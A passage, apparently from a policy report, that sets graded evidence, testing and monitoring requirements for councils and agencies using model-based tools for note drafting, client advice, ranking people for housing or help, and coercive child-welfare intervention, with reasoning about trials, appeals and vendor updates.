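|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting notes | Tests on the agency's own past cases, including copies that differ only in the client's gender or ethnicity | An independent comparison of random notes with recordings, with and without the tool; time saved after counting the time spent checking | Regular checks of random notes; new tests after each update |
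| Advising clients | Expert review of answers to several hundred real past questions, with no seriously harmful advice | Expert review of the pilot cases; a randomized comparison of how many clients resolve their problem; pooled results for small groups | Random reviews that follow up some clients; suspension after one confirmed case of serious harm |
| Ranking people for help | Accuracy and fairness on local records; a comparison with a simple scorecard; a trial run on current cases that staff cannot see | A preregistered randomized trial against the current method, with an outcome that matters to clients | A small random comparison group while the benefit is uncertain; results by group; checks on people ranked low |
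| Deciding on coercive intervention | Everything required for ranking; approval by an independent ethics committee; evidence that workers reject planted errors | Randomized trials at two or more sites, by researchers with no stake in the tool, that measure both harm prevented and needless intervention | Independent review every year, with published results; use ends unless the agency renews it |

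Ranking and coercion must also meet conditions that no amount of evidence can replace. The agency must publish its aim, tell people that it uses the tool, and let them appeal to someone who can change the decision. For coercion, a person should make every decision, and the software should not set a default.

The evidence required increases most between using a model to advise clients and using it to rank households for housing. A client who gets doubtful advice can sometimes ask elsewhere, but a household that is ranked too low may never learn that it missed out on a flat. A model that only drafts notes doesn't need a trial of long-term outcomes, because a council can check the notes against the recording.

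The two Colorado trials would not meet the standard for wider use in coercive decisions, though they are good grounds for further trials. Some people will find this too strict, because children may come to harm while researchers collect the data. The scheme gives more weight to the families who would be investigated because of a bad score, since they cannot refuse. A reader who weighs these harms differently could reasonably accept one strong trial.

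A small agency can rely on agencies with the same version, similar clients and similar staffing for most of the evidence it needs for wider use. It should still run the pre-pilot tests, which take days or weeks instead of years, on its own cases.

A tool's category depends on how it is used, and a vendor can change that use with an update. If a note-taking tool starts to suggest how urgent each case is, and managers sort their cases by those suggestions, the council is using it to rank people for help and needs the evidence required for ranking tools.
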